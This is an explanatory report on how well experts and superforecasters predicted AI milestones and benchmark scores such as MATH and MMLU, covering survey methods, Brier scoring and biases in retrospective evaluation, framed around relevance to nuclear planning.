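# AI capabilities that arrived before experts expected, and what this means for nuclear planning

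## How forecasts of AI are made and checked

Forecasting artificial intelligence means putting a date or a probability on something AI systems cannot yet do. People have done this since the field began, mostly in passing and about targets too vague to check later. Since 2016, researchers have collected forecasts more carefully, by asking in what year an AI system will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, fold laundry, or reach a given score on a particular exam. Some of these things have now happened.

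The record matters outside computing because nuclear planning decisions can depend on a forecast of AI, even if nobody writes it down. A navy that orders a missile submarine expects to keep it hidden for decades, whatever search technology is developed in that time. A government that uses AI in its nuclear warning systems has to judge what AI will do reliably, and when.

A *milestone* is a stated capability that AI either has or does not yet have, and a *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks on which researchers score AI systems. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means, roughly, a system at or above human level across most cognitive work. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that AGI is a single event that has not yet happened, so forecasters have no track record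 on it and the evidence of their accuracy has to come from smaller milestones.

### Four ways of asking

Surveys of AI researchers collect forecasts from the people who build the technology. The largest, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Grace and colleagues warn that these respondents are experts in AI research but may lack skill in forecasting.

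Forecasting tournaments put the same questions to domain experts, whom the organisers invite for their knowledge of the subject, and to superforecasters, generalists who were highly accurate in earlier tournaments. The main tournament discussed here is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which had 169 participants.

A standing panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so researchers can see when they change their minds. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed more than 330 specialists and 60 superforecasters in this way since 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The institute, which studies how well people predict, runs both LEAP and the XPT.

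Some yearly surveys of AI forecasts are open to anyone. The website AI Digest attracted 421 forecasters to its survey for 2025, mostly through social media and a newsletter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as fairly junior and inclined to expect fast progress. They are a narrow group, but the survey has the advantage of asking questions whose answers can be checked within twelve months.

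### Medians, curves and resolutions

The word "median" has two uses in this field. One forecaster's median is the date by which he or she thinks the event as likely as not. A group's median is the middle answer when everyone's answers stand in order. Organisers sometimes stack the two: the combined forecast in the AI Digest survey is, as the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains, the median of each person's median. There is a good reason to prefer a group's middle answer to any one member's. In the XPT it was more accurate than the individual forecasters by roughly one standard deviation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

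A median date comes from a probability distribution, a curve that gives for each year the chance that the milestone has arrived by then. Grace and colleagues start with three pairs of a probability and a year from each respondent (say 10% by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2080). They fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, average the curves, and read off the year in which the average reaches 50%. People usually call that year the median too, although it need not be the middle respondent's answer. It also depends on how the question is worded. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, while the other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities. On the 2023 question about machines outdoing humans at every task, the result was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 with fixed years.

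A forecast's range matters as much as its median. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 the median LEAP expert put AGI at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" is therefore a fair headline but slightly wrong, because someone who held exactly these views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and would reach even odds only between 2050 and 2065.

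*Resolving* a question means settling its answer once the outcome is known. This is easy when the question is about a medal, but AGI is harder to judge, so the institute will count AGI as having arrived when more than half of its panel agree that a written definition has been met. Some questions become impossible to resolve. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, would raise its own rating of how dangerously persuasive its models were, but the company then dropped the category. Sarma and colleagues argue that a question precise enough to resolve usually describes something narrower, and so easier to achieve, than the idea behind it, which probably makes forecast dates on public prediction platforms earlier than those in surveys.

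The *forecasting gap* is the time between a group's median forecast date and the date the capability arrived. If the median was 2030 and the capability arrived in 2025, it was five years early. "Early" always means before the median. An early arrival is not in itself a mistake, because even a group that judged its own uncertainty perfectly should see half of all milestones arrive before its median and half after. Arrival dates are also slightly uncertain. Grace and colleagues count a task as feasible when a top laboratory could manage it within a year "if they chose to". A public demonstration therefore gives only the latest possible date, and the true gap for an early arrival may be somewhat larger than the recorded one.

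### Scoring a probability

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that some AI system will pass a certain exam by the end of next year. The usual way to score this is to subtract 1 from the probability if the event happened, or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if no system passes and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if one does. A forecaster's Brier score is the average over all their questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

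On its own, the 0.81 is almost no evidence of a bad forecast, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. But if the same forecaster gives 10% to each of twenty exams and AI systems pass ten of them, the average Brier score is 0.41, worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. If 10% had been the right probability for each exam and the results were independent, ten or more passes would happen about once in 140,000 tries. Bad luck is therefore not a serious explanation, and the forecaster's probabilities were too low.

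The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to state something other than what they believed. His does the job. Someone who believes in a 70% chance of rain can expect a score of 0.21 by stating 70% and a worse one, 0.30, by bluffing with 100%. (Brier added up the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so his own scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are double the modern ones.)

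Brier also showed that a score means little without something to compare it with. In his worked example of ten forecasts, rain fell three times and the forecaster scored 0.19 on the old scale. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored a worse 0.42, so the forecaster had skill. People forecasting AI have not always beaten such simple methods. Across all the subjects of the XPT, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

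### A test score, a capability, a habit

Forecasts of AI go wrong in different ways depending on what they predict, but people often quote them as if they all predicted the same thing. Test scores are the easiest to forecast and check, but they are also the furthest from what planners care about. Developers train their systems with popular benchmarks in mind, and test questions leak into the training material. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, correctly filled in missing answer options from a well-known multiple-choice exam 57% of the time, which is hard to explain unless its training material included some of the questions.

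Forecasts can also target capability in real work, which a benchmark score may not reflect. Epoch AI gives the example of RE-Bench, a benchmark of seven machine-learning problems on which AI systems passed the human baseline in 2025. A high score on it does not show that AI can do a researcher's job, because the problems are tidy, with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code. People can also misjudge whether AI helps them. In a randomised trial of early-2025 coding tools, which Sarma and colleagues also describe, experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI but believed that it had made them 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, but benchmark forecasts still leave out the difference between how AI performs in a demonstration and how useful it is in daily work.

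Adoption means that people and organisations put the capability to use. It depends as much on price, law, liability and habit as on engineering. American factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into productivity gains across whole sectors. Generative AI has spread much faster, at least by number of users. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that it reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, though this figure does not show how deeply anyone's work has changed.

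Forecasts that seem to conflict can be compatible if one is about when AI will be able to do something and the other is about when it will be widely used. Sarma and colleagues imagine a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both could be right. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a lack of AI-driven trucks on the roads is not evidence against a forecast that AI will be able to drive one. Feasibility can matter more than adoption for military questions, because one state with one working system may be enough to upset another's plans long before the technology is in general use.

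### Two traps in looking back

Lists of forecasts that underestimated AI describe real errors, but they leave out forecasts that were accurate or too optimistic, and accurate forecasts make less interesting stories. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, asserts that AI capabilities "have consistently surprised experts for over a decade" and lists one underestimate after another. In the AI Digest survey, however, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best system reached 40.7%. Participants in the XPT, the tournament that produced some of the most quoted underestimates of AI, were much too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, which suggests that they did not underestimate technology in general.

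A list made up only of surprises can make unbiased forecasts look biased. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred events, about ten of them will happen, and a list of only those ten would suggest that the forecaster's estimates were too low. Checking every question on a list fixed in advance avoids this problem. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first large survey of researchers, set out such a list and noted that many of its milestones were expected within a decade, which would allow the experts' forecasts to be tested. Even a fixed list is slanted towards what interests the people who write the questions. About half of the AI Digest survey, for example, concerned benchmarks related to AI research itself, where progress has been quick.

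A list of AI milestones that have already arrived is bound to lean towards those that came early. In 2026, a milestone with a median forecast date of 2040 can only have arrived early or not at all. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Anyone looking for settled questions in 2025 could find that one only with the answer "no", since she would have turned 100 in 2026. A fair check also counts the milestones that are past their median date and still haven't arrived, or uses the probability that forecasters gave to arrival by now.

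The other mistake is to count each missed forecast as independent evidence. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) analyses forecasting contests in which outcomes are correlated. If all the events are perfectly correlated, a thousand of them provide no more information about who forecasts well than one does. If they fall into separate blocks of *b* events that always share an outcome, *m* events provide only as much information as *m/b* independent events.

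Suppose the twenty exams fall into four blocks of five, because the same advance in AI lets a system pass either all five exams in a block or none. Ten passes then amount to two blocks out of four. If each block had a true 10% chance of being passed, two or more would be passed about once in 19 tries, compared with once in 140,000 in the earlier calculation. The same results still suggest that the forecaster is too cautious, but the evidence is no longer overwhelming.

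Real AI questions fall somewhere between those extremes, and nobody knows exactly where. The four AI benchmark questions that resolved in the XPT all depended on how fast language models would improve, so together they provide more evidence than one independent question would, but much less than four would. Missed forecasts are stronger evidence when they involve different technologies and different years.

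Paleka and colleagues observe that a contestant can improve their chance of first place by committing to one guess about a big uncertain event and making every other answer follow from it, while an honest rival spreads the probabilities. Someone who topped an AI forecasting table by assuming fast progress everywhere may therefore have been right about only one thing. Forecasters also influence one another. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, and a median cancels only the errors that people make independently. If all 169 participants in a tournament start from the same wrong idea of how fast AI improves, their median will reflect that error.

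## What AI researchers predicted in the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI researchers predicted when AI would reach each milestone on the same list. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, helped run the first survey and ran the other two. The questions hardly changed, so the answers show how far off the forecasts were and whether researchers corrected them as AI improved.

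### Who answered

In May and June 2016, the survey organisers contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. In the summer of 2022, they contacted about 4,271 authors from the same conferences and received 738 responses (17%), according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). For the October 2023 survey, they included authors from six venues and offered each person $50. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses (15%).

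Each milestone forecast is based on fewer respondents than these totals, because nobody answered every question. In 2016, 42 people estimated the date for a high-school essay and 24 estimated the date for the computer game StarCraft. In 2023, each respondent estimated dates for four of the 39 tasks, which produced around 250 estimates per task.

Low response rates could mean that only enthusiasts replied. Grace and colleagues checked for this in 2023 and found that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. But citation counts made no significant difference to forecasts of human-level AI, and only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when it would arrive. So enthusiasts did not dominate the survey, but the 7.6% figure also suggests that most respondents had not thought much about the question.

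*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a follow-up survey of people from the 2016 survey, held three years later, and matches the answers of 49 of them across the two surveys. However, the organisers reworded many of the questions, and AI Impacts warns that much of the data is not directly comparable with the rest of the series.

### What counts as beating humans at Go

Each milestone came with a short description, and a forecast can look like an absurd mistake without it. Go is the best example. The researchers' median date for the Go milestone was 2034, even though AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, two months before the first survey opened.

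The Go milestone required an AI system to defeat the best players after training on only as many games as they had played. The organisers estimated that Lee had played about 50,000 games in his lifetime and AlphaGo perhaps a hundred million, mostly against itself. A system would therefore have to learn from about 2,000 times fewer games than AlphaGo. AlphaGo's victory did not show whether a system could do this.

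Other descriptions contain conditions that their short labels omit. The essay must "receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors". Experienced listeners must be unable to tell the song from a new one by, for example, Taylor Swift. The 2023 survey added seven tasks, most of which an AI system must finish without further human help. One is to build a website that handles payments, from the pages customers see to the secure connection with a payment service. Another is to download an open language model and fine-tune it (train it further) to improve its score on a chosen benchmark.

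### The dates, and what happened

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article for the magazine *Asterisk*, the writer Scott Alexander listed the 2016 and 2022 medians for all 32 original milestones and judged which ones AI had reached. His 2016 dates differ from those in the original paper, sometimes by years, so the table gives both. Grace and colleagues plot most of the 2023 medians without printing the numbers, so the 2023 column gives only upper limits. "Not by 2023" means Alexander judged that AI had not reached the milestone when he wrote.

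| Milestone | 2016, as published | 2016, per Alexander | 2022, per Alexander | 2023 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | 2027 | by 2028 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code from a specification and examples | 2024 | 2026 | 2025 | by 2028 | 2021 |
| Answer factual questions that have no settled answer | 2026 | 2026 | 2032 | by 2028 | 2022 |
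| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | by 2028 | 2023 |
| Fake a new song by a popular musician | 2027 | 2026 | 2027 | by 2028 | no firm date |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 | by 2028 | not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | 2021–22 | 2027 | by 2033 | not by 2023 |
| Beat the best Go players after equal practice | 2034 | 2024–25 | 2032 | by 2033 | not by 2023 |
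| Build a payment site from scratch | not asked | not asked | not asked | by 2028 | 2026 at the latest |
| Fine-tune a language model | not asked | not asked | not asked | by 2028 | 2025 at the latest |

Grace and colleagues highlighted three tasks that respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028: building a payment site, creating a song and fine-tuning a language model. Two of the three became feasible before then, although neither has an exact date.

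Fine-tuning is the clearer case. The description requires only some improvement on the chosen benchmark, and RE-Bench, where AI systems passed the human baseline in 2025, includes harder fine-tuning problems. AI systems could therefore do this task by 2025 at the latest, and may well have been able to do it earlier.

The evidence for the payment site is less direct. By 2026 AI agents often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and building a small shop connected to a standard payment service is roughly that size of job. The description covers building the site. A strict reader could object that somebody still has to open the merchant account, but that is more a legal step than a technical one.

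It is harder to tell whether AI has met the song milestone. Someone would have to play experienced listeners a real new song and an AI-made one without telling them which was which. A convincing fake on the internet is weaker evidence than it seems, because a person may have written and sung it and used AI only to change the voice. A lack of good fakes would not show that the milestone is unmet either, because AI companies have good legal reasons not to imitate a star, and the survey's rule is to ignore whether a laboratory would choose to do the task.

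### "Just right" in 2016, badly wrong in 2022

Alexander judged the 2016 forecasts "just right" overall. By his count, six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later. Only the Angry Birds milestone had fallen outside the experts' 90% confidence range.

Alexander then scored the 2022 survey and found nine milestones early and none late. None could have been late yet, because he was writing in 2023 and the earliest median forecast was 2024. Stronger evidence is that the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving by the time they did. With 32 milestones on the list, sound forecasts would have produced about three such surprises at most. The eight are not independent, though, since Alexander's judges credited five milestones to a single product, ChatGPT.

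Three of the nine had arrived before the survey began. In 2019 Pluribus, a poker program, beat professionals including a World Series champion, and all three of Alexander's judges agreed that this met the poker milestone. The median forecast for it in the 2022 survey was 2027. Perhaps respondents suspected a trick when they saw an old achievement on the list. Alexander tests this idea with the five ChatGPT milestones, which had not yet been met when the survey closed. The median forecasts for those were four to ten years away, and ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed.

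His explanation is that people without a worked-out view pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, so they say a hard but possible task is "five or ten years away" whenever they are asked. If so, forecast dates should move later as time passes, and between 2016 and 2022 the date for the typical milestone did move three years later. His tables contain further support that he does not mention. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years away, and in 2022, 22 of them were exactly five or ten years away. It is unlikely that so many unrelated problems, from assembling Lego to transcribing speech, would all be solved in a round number of years.

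The researchers were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would master tasks. Alexander puts the correlation between the predicted and actual order at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In both surveys, Angry Birds was among the tasks they expected soonest, but AI had still not beaten it when Alexander wrote.

This suggests that the 2016 forecasts did well partly by luck. An estimate of ten years for most language tasks was not far wrong in 2016, because language models became good at them in about six years, but much the same estimate was badly wrong in 2022.

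### Which median, and whose reading

The "just right" verdict also depends on the choice of median. Of ten of the eleven 2016 milestones that Alexander marks as achieved, six were early by his own dates, two were exactly on time and two were late. By the dates in the original paper, nine of the same ten were early and one, sorting long lists of numbers, arrived in the expected year. The typical gap between expected and actual dates is then about three years.

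The dates probably differ because they were calculated differently. The published dates come from averaged probability curves, while Alexander's round-number dates look more like the median answers of respondents who gave years. Neither method is wrong, but the high-school essay forecast, famous for being exactly right, is exactly right only under the second method, since the published date was 2026.

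Nine of the ten milestones counted came early, but this does not prove that the 2016 researchers were too cautious, because the count leaves out overdue milestones. On Alexander's reading, three had not been achieved by their published dates: Angry Birds, StarCraft and folding laundry. A fourth, beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play, was just falling due. The researchers tended to predict dates that were too late for language and too early for some games and physical work, a pattern hidden by a single verdict on the whole list.

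A scorer must also decide what each description means, and reasonable people disagree. Alexander himself judged two of them inconsistently. In his 2016 table, AI can already transcribe accented speech as well as a human and make a realistic video of a scene from a new angle, but in his 2022 table both are still unmet. Using the stricter reading throughout would have changed the 2016 score from six early and six late to four early and six late, and the experts would have seemed too optimistic. Using the looser reading throughout would have given the 2022 survey eleven early arrivals instead of nine.

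The two best-documented disputes are over the essay and StarCraft. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, initially counted StarCraft as won and the essay as not yet achieved. A commenter on the post objected to both verdicts. Alexander counts the essay as achieved and StarCraft as not yet won.

Alexander's table shortens the essay task to "an essay for a high school history class", which ChatGPT could plainly write. The full description is more demanding, because the essay must also earn a high grade and get past plagiarism detectors. ChatGPT could easily earn a pass mark, but a high grade was harder. In 2016 "plagiarism detectors" meant software that looks for copied text, which a newly written essay will normally pass. Schools have since bought tools that try to recognise AI writing, and a scorer who includes those may never be able to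 settle the question. It seems fairer to judge the forecasts by what the words meant when the survey was answered. The survey's definition of feasibility also supports a lenient reading, because it is hard to argue that in 2023 no leading laboratory could have built such a system within a year. Alexander's arrival date therefore stands, but measured against the published median, the essay came three years early, not on time.

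The StarCraft milestone, by contrast, took longer than predicted. It requires an AI to beat the best human players at least half the time while playing from a video of the screen. In 2019 AlphaStar, another DeepMind system, could beat 99.8% of human players but not the champions, as the commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* points out. Someone could argue that DeepMind would have closed the gap with another year of work, making the milestone feasible by about 2020, two years before the published median, but this is speculative, as the commenter acknowledges. Judging by AlphaStar's results, the milestone was still unmet in 2023, at least a year after the 2022 median.

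Some of the 2022 respondents may also have read the poker question strictly. Winning the World Series of Poker means outlasting thousands of players over many days, while Pluribus beat small tables of professionals, so a researcher who knew all about Pluribus could still answer 2027. Strict reading does not explain all of the survey's errors, however. The 2022 panel was also wrong about implementing quicksort, a standard way to sort a list, in Python, and that task leaves much less room for interpretation.

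Some descriptions are loose in the other direction. One milestone requires an AI to explain its moves in any computer game in a way that "feels concise and complete to a layman". An explanation can feel complete and still be false. Alexander counts this milestone as met in 2022, four years early, but by then AI could only talk convincingly about its moves, not reliably explain why it made them. Anyone who planned to depend on such explanations would need a stricter test.

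### How the forecasts moved after ChatGPT

The 2023 survey took place about fourteen months after the 2022 survey, with ChatGPT's release in between. Among the 32 tasks in both surveys, the predicted date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11. Grace and colleagues report that the dates moved 1.0 year earlier on average. Because more than a year had also passed between the surveys, the average predicted date was a little over two years closer than in 2022.

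That reversed the earlier trend. Grace and colleagues also compared forecasts for 18 tasks with the 2016 results. Even after a year of startling products, researchers in 2023 placed 15 of those tasks further in the future than the 2016 respondents had.

The change also varied widely between tasks. Among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, the predicted wait fell by a statistically significant amount for only seven of the 32 tasks. It fell most for writing a bestselling book, by about six years, and fell by five years for answering questions that have no settled answer. It hardly changed for proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. Over the same months, the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved thirteen years earlier, far more than the change for the average task could explain.

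The full results appeared in a journal in October 2025, so forecasts quoted from that version can seem two years more recent than they are. The LEAP panel is a better guide to what experts have thought since, but it has a different mix of respondents, and its answers are not a direct continuation of this series.

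## Exam benchmarks: the MATH and MMLU forecasts

Exam benchmarks leave less room for dispute than survey milestones such as writing a good history essay, because the result is a percentage. Since 2021, several groups of forecasters have predicted AI scores on two exams, MATH and MMLU, in some cases for money.

### What the two exams ask

MATH is a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions. In one of the easier examples in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the task is to find how many different pairs he can choose. The answer is seven, made up of one pair of yellows and six pairs of mixed colours. The system must produce the final answer itself rather than pick from a list of options, and a program checks that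 it matches the correct one.

Hendrycks and colleagues also gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. The best AI system they tested on the full exam got 6.9%.

MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from practice exams and other free material online (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). In one medical question, a man has too little calcium in his blood after a surgeon removes his thyroid gland and ties off several bleeding vessels on the left side of his neck. The test-taker must choose which of four vessels the surgeon damaged. The answer is a branch of the thyrocervical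 trunk, which supplies the glands that control calcium.

Each MMLU question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Non-specialists hired online scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts in each subject would score about 89.8%. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, scored 43.9%.

MATH looked like by far the harder exam for AI. The newsletter Import AI (2021) covered it under the headline "The unbeatable MATH benchmark". The benchmark's creators calculated that if existing trends continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to score 40%. GPT-3 had 1.75 × 10¹¹ parameters.

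### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley who had helped create both exams, opened a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Entrants gave probability distributions for the best score any AI system would have achieved by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025 on MATH, MMLU and two tests of computer vision. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, with more allotted to the later years. With 60 to 70 entrants, that averaged about $80 per person per benchmark.

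Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported the first results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | recognising images altered to fool AI | 70.4% | 66.6% |

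The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the ranges that entrants had given a 90% chance of containing them. The MATH result was far outside, as entrants had considered any score above 20% extremely unlikely, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. If forecasters judge their uncertainty well and the four results are independent, two or more will fall outside such ranges about 5% of the time. The MATH and MMLU results weren't independent, since both depended on language models, so bad luck is an unconvincing explanation mainly because the MATH error was so large.

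The MATH forecast was about three years too late. The entrants had expected a score of 52% in June 2025, and AI came within two points of that in June 2022. The MMLU forecasts went out of date even sooner. The contest closed at the end of September 2021, and in December *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reported that DeepMind's Gopher had scored 60%, above the forecast for June 2022. In March 2022, DeepMind's next model, Chinchilla, scored 67.6%, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), passing the 63.4% forecast for June 2023.

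The size of the error in the MATH forecast was partly due to timing. Google's researchers published the score of 50.3%, from a model called Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the day that counted for the contest. The previous best was about 7%, so if they had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high. The later forecasts would still have been much too low. The same entrants expected 21% by June 2023, and the best score by then was 69.6%.

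Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, for a forecast of the MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance to a score above 50.3% by then, but Minerva reached 50.3% in 2022. This suggests that the entrants' low forecasts weren't only due to a lack of effort, which the small prizes may have encouraged.

Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, later estimated a 40% chance that his MMLU range would have included the result if he could have made it wider. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would have been above his range even then. The limit may explain part of the MMLU error, but very little of the MATH error.

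AI researchers would probably have done no better than the contest's forecasters. Steinhardt had been surprised by how high the contest's MATH forecasts were, and he believes he expects faster progress than most of his colleagues do. No one recorded those colleagues' forecasts in advance, so his comparison with them is only an impression.

### The second year

In July 2022, just after the first results, Steinhardt registered forecasts for June 2023. The results that month were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, the second from GPT-4. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) places the MATH result at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, about as good as a forecaster can hope for with two questions. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, was slightly better.

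Hypermind's forecasters could also revise their predictions until mid-August 2022. They corrected their MATH forecast, and the result fell inside their new range, but the MMLU result was again far outside the range they gave. Their middle forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had already pointed out that combining the strengths of Minerva and Chinchilla, both public, could give about 74.2%. These scores could therefore be forecast a year ahead from public information, but one large surprise was not enough to get everyone to do so.

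Some people also knew more than the public did. A commenter on Steinhardt's post said he skipped the MMLU questions in both the Hypermind contest and the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, because he had learned GPT-4's score many months before the model's release. The XPT closed in October 2022, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. If he is right, other participants were still forecasting a score that OpenAI had already achieved.

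### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT was broader, with questions that also covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters and half were domain experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then debated within their own half and later in mixed groups, and could revise their forecasts along the way. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and explanations that helped others forecast better. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of debate on existential risk hardly changed either side's views.

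By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Three concerned AI exam scores in 2024, on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. All three scores were higher than participants had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Benchmark | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
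|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts' errors were fairly mild. An event given a 43.5% chance is no surprise when it happens, and one given 21.4% should happen about one time in five. If the three results had been independent, the chance of all three together would have been 2.3% by the experts' figures and 0.13% by the superforecasters'. If a single advance had produced all three, the chance could have been as high as 21.4% and 7.2% respectively. The true figure for each group lies somewhere between, so the superforecasters look too pessimistic, and the experts may have been too. Both groups gave even lower probabilities to an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

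The superforecasters erred partly because they missed a recent result. In the first stage, around July 2022, they gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024, although Minerva scored 50.3% at about that time. They later raised their forecasts. Steinhardt suggests that some may have run out of time in the first stage, and that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva.

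The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had predicted 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on both the climate and the AI questions. Their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters' on climate but more accurate on AI. The experts may know more about AI, or specialists in general may expect a lot from technology and happened to be right about AI. Three exam scores and two climate questions are too few to tell which. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

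The participants' combined median forecast may have been slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but like the individual forecasts, it didn't beat a rule that extended the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, such simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. This is a good reason to start from a simple rule on most subjects, but it isn't evidence that one would have predicted the MATH score.

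The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term dangers deserve more trust, but it found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of existential risk. How accurately someone forecast the exam scores is therefore no reason to give more or less weight to their view on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

### Why the forecasts were too low

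Scores on MATH followed an almost flat curve in 2021, so the 2022 error can't be explained by forecasters refusing to extend a steep one, as people often claim. The largest GPT-3 model scored 5.2%, less than a version of GPT-2 that had under a hundredth of its parameters but some extra training in mathematics. Extending that trend would have meant predicting almost no progress, as the exam's creators did with their estimate of 10³⁵ parameters.

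What changed was mainly the method. Google's researchers took a large language model, trained it further on mathematical text and had it write out its reasoning. They ran it many times on each problem and took the most common answer. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues had found that writing out the steps first made answers worse. They had also written that large gains on MATH would probably need new algorithms, not just bigger models, and this was largely right. The surprise was that it took little more than a year. (Size probably mattered as well, since the written steps began to help only once models were good enough to get most of them right.)

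Forecasters in 2021 could not have known which method would work, but they had reason to be more uncertain. A commenter on Steinhardt's 2022 review points out that researchers had tried only a couple of approaches on MATH, and that scores on LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. The MMLU paper adds that AI systems had passed the human level on GLUE, a set of language tests, within a year, and had roughly matched it on a harder successor in about the same time. Scores on new benchmarks often rise quickly. A forecaster who looked at that history would still have put the median forecast for MATH well below 50%, but would have given a jump to that level much more than a negligible chance.

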